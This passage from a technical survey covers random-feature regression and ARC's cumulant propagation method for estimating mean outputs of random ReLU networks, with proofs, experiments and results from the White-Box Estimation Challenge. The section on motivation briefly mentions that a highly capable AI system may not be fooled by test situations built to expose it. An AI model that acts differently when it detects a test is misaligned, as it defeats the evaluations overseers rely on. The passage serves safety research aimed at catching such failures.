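Since $c$ is at most 1, each layer replaces the ridge parameter with a larger one. For centred ReLU with $r=\tfrac12$ and one hidden layer, a ridge parameter of $\lambda=0.1$ on the hidden features corresponds to 0.60 on the inputs. The recursion starts from the spectrum of the inputs. If $a_1=0$, the layers before the last do not affect $g$, which equals $1/(c+\lambda)$.

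The table is for Gaussian inputs with $n_0=n=2P$ and $\lambda=s^2=0.1$. The activations have zero mean and mean square one. Predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 1.1.

| Activation | $a_1^2$ | Eigenvalue variance, 1 layer | Eigenvalue variance, 5 layers | Test error, 1 layer | Test error, 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.674 | 0.674 |
| ReLU | 0.733 | 0.77 | 1.06 | 0.569 | 0.519 |
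| tanh | 0.930 | 0.93 | 2.16 | 0.500 | 0.345 |
| Identity | 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.468 | 0.233 |

The error falls with depth because the target is built from the same features. A wider spectrum concentrates the target's variance in fewer directions, which fewer examples can determine. For a target that does not come from the network, depth may just as well increase the error.

*Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning* (Schröder, Cui and colleagues, 2023) derives the error for this matched target from a theorem on deep feature matrices. The printed formula treats the covariance of the features over new inputs as independent of the training features. Both depend on the same weights, so the formula is correct only when this covariance is a multiple of the identity, as it is for $a_1=0$.

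For preactivations of any variance $q_\ell$, they describe each layer by two coefficients,

$$\alpha_\ell=\mathbb E\big[\phi'(\sqrt{q_\ell}Z)\big],\qquad \beta_\ell^2=\mathbb E\big[\phi(\sqrt{q_\ell}Z)^2\big]-q_\ell\,\alpha_\ell^2,$$

and replace the layer by $h_\ell=\alpha_\ell W_\ell h_{\ell-1}+\beta_\ell\xi_\ell$, with fresh Gaussian noise $\xi_\ell$ for every input. The real features contain no randomness once the weights are fixed. The noise stands for the part of the activation that no linear function of the previous layer can reproduce.

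They conjecture that this noisy linear network has the same test error as the real one for any convex loss and targets generated by a different random network. Simulations with 1,000-dimensional inputs agreed closely with this conjecture for both squared and logistic loss.

The noisy linear network also explains the shape of the learning curves. With a weak ridge penalty, the test error can peak at $P=n_0$, where the linear part becomes able to fit the training data exactly, and again at $P=n$, where the noise part becomes able to do so. More noise lowers the first peak and raises the second. In their example with layers four times as wide as the input, adding tanh layers raised the first peak and lowered the second, because the effective noise decreased with depth. Adding layers with a nearly linear clipped activation had the opposite effect.

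### What the scaling excludes

The theorems for deep features assume that depth stays fixed while the numbers of inputs, units and input components grow in proportion. They require activations with bounded slope and zero mean under Gaussian input. Fan and Wang also require a bounded second derivative, which excludes ReLU. If the mean is not zero, a few very large eigenvalues appear.

When the layer widths are much larger than the number of data points, $r$ tends to zero and regression on the features matches regression with the infinite-width kernel. *Deformed semicircle law and concentration of nonlinear random matrices* (2021) proves this for one hidden layer and describes the remaining fluctuations of the spectrum.

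The condition on the inputs is the most restrictive. If the input dimension stays fixed, the correlations between inputs are not small, so the whole correlation map matters, as in the angular power spectra of an earlier section. If $P$ grows as $n_0^2$, the quadratic term in $\kappa$ contributes as much as the linear one. Under proportional scaling, the equivalent network cannot learn a quadratic function of the inputs because the quadratic part of the features acts as noise. Clustered data can also make the quadratic term matter, and *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data* (2026) develops quadratic equivalents for classes that no linear boundary separates.

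*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) studies a student network trained on the predictions of a weaker teacher and obtains the test errors of both networks from fixed-point equations. It derives these equations for Gaussian features and assumes they also hold for ReLU features, which simulations support.

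## Averaging over inputs when the weights are fixed

The results so far mostly average over the weights. The quenched average from the first section, which is one particular network's mean output over random inputs, has a simple exact formula only for one hidden layer. In wide, shallow networks, however, algorithms can now estimate it with far less computation than sampling.

The network has ReLU activations, no biases, and width $n$ in every layer, and its weights have variance $2/n$. The input $X$ has $n$ independent standard Gaussian components. We want to compute the mean $m=\mathbb E_X[f(X)]$ of one output unit.

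The kernel gives the typical size of $m$. The square of a mean is the average of $f(X)f(X')$ over two independent inputs, so averaging over the weights as well gives

$$\mathbb E[m^2]=\mathbb E_{X,X'}[K(X,X')].$$

Independent inputs in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal and nearly equal in length. In a wide ReLU network, $m^2$ is therefore on average a fraction $\kappa^{(L)}(0)$ of the mean squared output. This fraction is 0.318 with one hidden layer and 0.681 with four. It is close to zero for activations with zero Gaussian mean, because they make the outputs at such inputs nearly independent.

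### One hidden layer, and the trouble with two

For one hidden layer, the formula from the first section is exact at any width. A hidden unit with weight vector $w$ has mean $\|w\|/\sqrt{2\pi}$ after ReLU, and it contributes this mean times its output weight.

A second-layer unit receives a weighted sum of rectified Gaussians that all depend on the same input. The mean and variance of this sum are still elementary, because the variance involves only pairs of hidden units, which the arc-cosine formula covers. But the unit's mean after ReLU depends on the whole distribution of the sum, which is not Gaussian.

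For example, let two hidden units have perpendicular weight vectors of length one, and let a second-layer unit compute the first minus the second. The mean of this difference after ReLU is exactly $1/(2\sqrt\pi)\approx0.282$. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the difference would give 0.329, which is 17% too high.

With $n$ hidden units, the first layer divides the input space into as many as $2^n$ cones, and a second-layer preactivation is a different linear function on each. Integrating exactly over these cones requires orthant probabilities, which have no elementary formula in general. But in a wide random network, the random signs of the weights make most of the non-Gaussian contributions cancel. For typical weights, the third and fourth cumulants of a second-layer preactivation are of order $1/n$.

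### Cumulant propagation

Wu and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI safe, use this in a method called cumulant propagation. Without running any inputs, the method carries an approximate description of a whole layer's distribution through the network, consisting of the cumulants over the inputs up to some order $K$. The odd cumulants do not vanish, unlike those over random weights in earlier sections.

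For $K=2$ the description is the mean vector $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the layer:

1. At the input, $\mu=0$ and $\Sigma=I$.
2. A weight matrix $W$ turns these into $W\mu$ and $W\Sigma W^T$. This step is exact.
3. At the activation, the method treats the preactivations as jointly Gaussian. Write $\sigma_i^2=\Sigma_{ii}$ and $t_i=\mu_i/\sigma_i$, and let $\Phi$ and $g$ be the distribution function and density of a standard Gaussian. For ReLU, the new mean of unit $i$ is $\sigma_i\,[t_i\Phi(t_i)+g(t_i)]$, its new mean square is $\sigma_i^2\,[(1+t_i^2)\Phi(t_i)+t_i\,g(t_i)]$, and its new covariance with another unit $j$ is $\Sigma_{ij}\,\Phi(t_i)\,\Phi(t_j)$.
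4. After the last weight matrix, $\mu$ is the estimate.

The covariance rule is the first term of a Hermite series in powers of $\Sigma_{ij}$. If the two units have mean zero, variance one and correlation $\rho$, the full series is $\rho/4+\rho^2/(4\pi)+\cdots$, the same series that gave the ReLU correlation map. The correlation between two different units is typically of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the omitted terms are of order $1/n$.

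For the variance of a single unit, $\rho=1$, so the later terms do not shrink, and the first term alone would give 0.25 instead of 0.341 at any width. Step 3 therefore computes each unit's variance from its exact mean square. For higher orders, Wu and colleagues do the same for every cumulant in which a unit appears more than once, by expanding powers of the activation as well as the activation itself.

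With $K=3$, the method also stores the third cumulants of all triples of units. A weight matrix acts on each of the three indices:

$$T'_{abc}=\sum_{i,j,k}W_{ai}\,W_{bj}\,W_{ck}\,T_{ijk}.$$

At the activation, each new cumulant is a sum of products of Hermite coefficients and old cumulants. The method drops the terms that become negligible as width grows, along with all cumulants above order $K$. When $K$ is odd, it keeps one extra number, a sum over certain entries of the next cumulant. For $K=1$ this number is the total variance of the layer. Without the extra number and the special treatment of repeated units, the error in tests of the method no longer fell with width.

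At width 1,024, the third cumulants have about a billion entries, so Wu and colleagues avoid writing them out. According to *Everything we tried*, 504aldo's account of a contest estimator based on this method, each ReLU layer adds its own source of non-Gaussianity, which one can store as a few $n\times n$ matrices and carry forward by multiplying them by the later weights. The next ReLU layer needs only the entries $T_{iii}$ and $T_{iij}$ of the third cumulant tensor $T$.

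### Error and cost

Random sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ inputs to reach a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$. Each input takes about $n^2$ operations per layer, so the total is of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$. Wu and colleagues proved that cumulant propagation reaches the same error in order $n/\varepsilon^2$ operations if $\varepsilon^2$ is at most of order $1/n^2$, and that it matches sampling for larger errors.

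The theorem assumes a fixed depth, independent Gaussian weights, polynomial activations, and a tolerance that shrinks no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. It bounds the error on average over the weights, so the error for an individual network may be larger. Requiring polynomial activations excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues expect the proof to extend to general activations.

The table shows where the gain comes from, with constants and the dependence on depth left out.

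| Order $K$ | Mean squared error | Operations | Sampling error for the same operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1/n$ | $n^2$ | $1$ |
| 2 | $1/n^2$ | $n^3$ | $1/n$ |
| 3 | $1/n^3$ | $n^3$ | $1/n$ |
| 4 | $1/n^4$ | $n^4$ | $1/n^2$ |

Because of the compressed storage, the computation for the third order grows no faster in powers of $n$ than for the second. The third row shows a gain of $n^2$, but only a factor of $n$ is guaranteed, because a target error just below $1/n^3$ already requires the fourth order.

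The method does worse in deeper networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its error, relative to the variance of a single sample, is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$. In their tests at width 256, the error grew roughly as $L^K$. Sampling error, relative to the same variance, does not depend on depth. The number of operations in the compressed version also grows as $L^2$ rather than $L$, because every layer adds a source that has to be propagated through all later layers.

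### Experiments

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They estimated the true means from $2^{34}$ samples, about 17 billion. At width 256, the best versions matched the error of sampling with about a thousandth of the arithmetic at two hidden layers and between a tenth and a hundredth at four. With eight hidden layers, the fourth-order version was worse than sampling. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on plain sampling by at most about a factor of 10.

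The error fell as $1/n^K$ at large widths, as predicted, but in narrow networks a higher order could increase it. Results were similar for GELU and for tanh with biases. Without biases, a tanh network is an odd function, so its mean is zero. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often took longer to run than sampling because the researchers had not optimised the code.

The largest advantage was for rare events. The test replaced the last ReLU with a function that is 1 when the preactivation exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the mean output is a probability $p$. With $N$ samples, the standard error of the usual estimate is about $\sqrt{p/N}$. When $p<1/N$, this is larger than $p$, so guessing zero is more accurate than sampling.

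At width 256 with four hidden layers, the third-order method used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples. Its relative error was below 30% for probabilities around $2\times10^{-6}$, about a hundred times smaller than $1/5{,}695$. It remained better than every alternative tested for probabilities down to nearly $2\times10^{-8}$.

### Why estimate without sampling

The motive is AI safety. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) describes the hope that researchers could monitor a model's training, record the structure that training adds to the weights, use that record to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower the estimate. Unlike testing, this would not require an input on which the failure occurs. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* adds that a highly capable system may not be fooled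 by test situations built to expose it.

Such a plan needs estimators that are never worse than random sampling. ARC conjectures that, for any computation with a random input, some "mechanistic" estimator of the average output meets this standard, and calls this the matching sampling principle. A mechanistic estimator deduces its answer from the structure of the computation instead of generalising from sampled outputs. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition, so the principle is not yet a precise mathematical statement.

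For trained or chosen parameters, the estimator also receives information about how they came about. The intuition is that checking cases blindly should never beat choosing deliberately which ones to check. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this has strong implications. For example, one could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without playing any games.

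The evidence consists of worked cases. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* estimates averages of products of many random factors, such as orthant probabilities for randomly drawn planes. The method multiplies in one factor at a time and after each step keeps only the part of the result that matters most for the remaining factors. It matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors, for these probabilities and for counting the solutions of random logical formulas. It is further behind sampling for permanents of random matrices with entries 0 and 1.

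A stronger conjecture turned out to be false. The squared error of sampling falls as $1/t$ with the number of samples $t$, so its sum over all $t$ is infinite. ARC had conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has a finite sum, which amounts to a logarithmic speedup. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report such estimators for several problems, including the value of a contraction of random tensors. They also report a counterexample to the general claim, which an internal OpenAI model found and proved. The counterexample leaves the original principle open, since that principle requires only that a mechanistic estimator match sampling.

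### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd made the problem a public contest. Entrants write a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and returns the mean of every unit in the last hidden layer. The score, where lower is better, is the mean squared error multiplied by the fraction of the computing budget used, with a minimum multiplier. Any method is allowed, including sampling.

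The warm-up round used width 256 and 8 hidden layers. Phase 1, announced in AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), raised the depth to 32. The budget allowed about 65,000 samples, and sampling won. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published methods, explains that cumulant propagation failed because, at this weight scale, each layer passes on an error in the means at almost its full size, so the errors of all 32 layers accumulate. Adding the third cumulant reduced the error 46-fold at depth 4 but only 1.3-fold at depth 32.

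The best published entries of that phase evaluated the network on a carefully chosen set of inputs. Because $f(cx)=c\,f(x)$ for $c>0$, the length of the input contributes a known factor, and only the average over directions remains to be computed. Several teams used the same 66,048 directions, which give the exact average of every polynomial of degree up to five.

The infinite-width kernel measures how good such a set is. For directions $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the expected squared error over random networks is proportional to

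$$\frac1{N^2}\sum_{a,b}\kappa^{(L)}(x_a\cdot x_b)-\mathbb E\big[\kappa^{(L)}(x\cdot x')\big],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent random directions. For depth 32, the entrant Kellen Heraty proved, with computer-certified arithmetic, that no fixed set of this size with non-negative weights can reduce the error by more than a small fraction of one per cent. The update to *A technique census of Phase 1* reports this result. It also describes an improved cumulant method whose error was 77% below that of the standard third-order one and still about eight times that of the fixed directions.

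For the second phase, the organisers changed the network to width 1,024 and 16 hidden layers to make cumulant methods more competitive, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The ratio $L/n$ fell from $1/8$ to $1/64$, so the conjectured bound for the third-order method fell by a factor of 512. Wu and colleagues had beaten sampling on four-layer networks with the same ratio.

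The ranking had reversed by September 2026, about a month before submissions closed. 504aldo was in about tenth place with a third-order method and a mean squared error of $2.1\times10^{-8}$, compared with $3.9\times10^{-6}$ for the organisers' covariance propagation. Adjusted for computation, 504aldo's score was about 200 times better than that of the sampling methods that had led the first phase. The leaders, who had not published their methods, had errors between $1.7$ and $2.0\times10^{-8}$ and used about 15% of the compute budget, compared with 504aldo's 25%. These are leaderboard figures, and AIcrowd awards the prizes after running the final entries on new networks.

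The published third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the compute budget. Much of 504aldo's reduction in compute came from observing that the contributions of early layers lie close to a space of much lower dimension once they have passed through several weight matrices. Omitting even one of these contributions made the error about four times larger. A second shortcut replaced most of the fourth-cumulant information with a multiple of the covariance matrix, using one fitted number per layer. This roughly halved the error, though it is not known why.

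### Narrow, deep and trained networks

Every guarantee so far assumes that width grows while depth stays fixed. If depth grows in proportion to width, the conjectured error $(L/n)^K$ does not shrink as the network grows, and no known method of this kind provably matches sampling. Wu and colleagues believe a method can be found whose error does not increase with depth.

The problem is also open when the width is fixed and the tolerance keeps shrinking. Raising $K$ may not help there, because the cumulant expansion behaves like a series that eventually diverges. In one Phase 1 test at width 256 and depth 32, which used accurately measured moments instead of propagated ones, the estimate of the last layer improved up to fourth order and then got worse.

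The higher cumulants may not stay small after training, because the cancellations that keep them small depend on random signs. For example, if a trained second-layer unit takes input from only one first-layer unit, its preactivation is a rectified Gaussian with a skewness of about 1.64 at any width, whereas the skewness in a random network is of order $1/n$. Wu and colleagues used gradient descent on their estimate of the loss to train a student of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples, perhaps because the estimates have good guarantees only for random weights.

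The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proposes giving the estimator advice, updated at every training step, about which higher-order deviations to track. One form of advice would be a structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. ARC does not expect this form to work as stated, because a network could begin by computing a function of its own weights that is easy to evaluate but practically impossible to invert. A compact description of the weights would then be the wrong thing to look for. Even with good advice, the method needs an input distribution with a known formula, but real data come only as examples.
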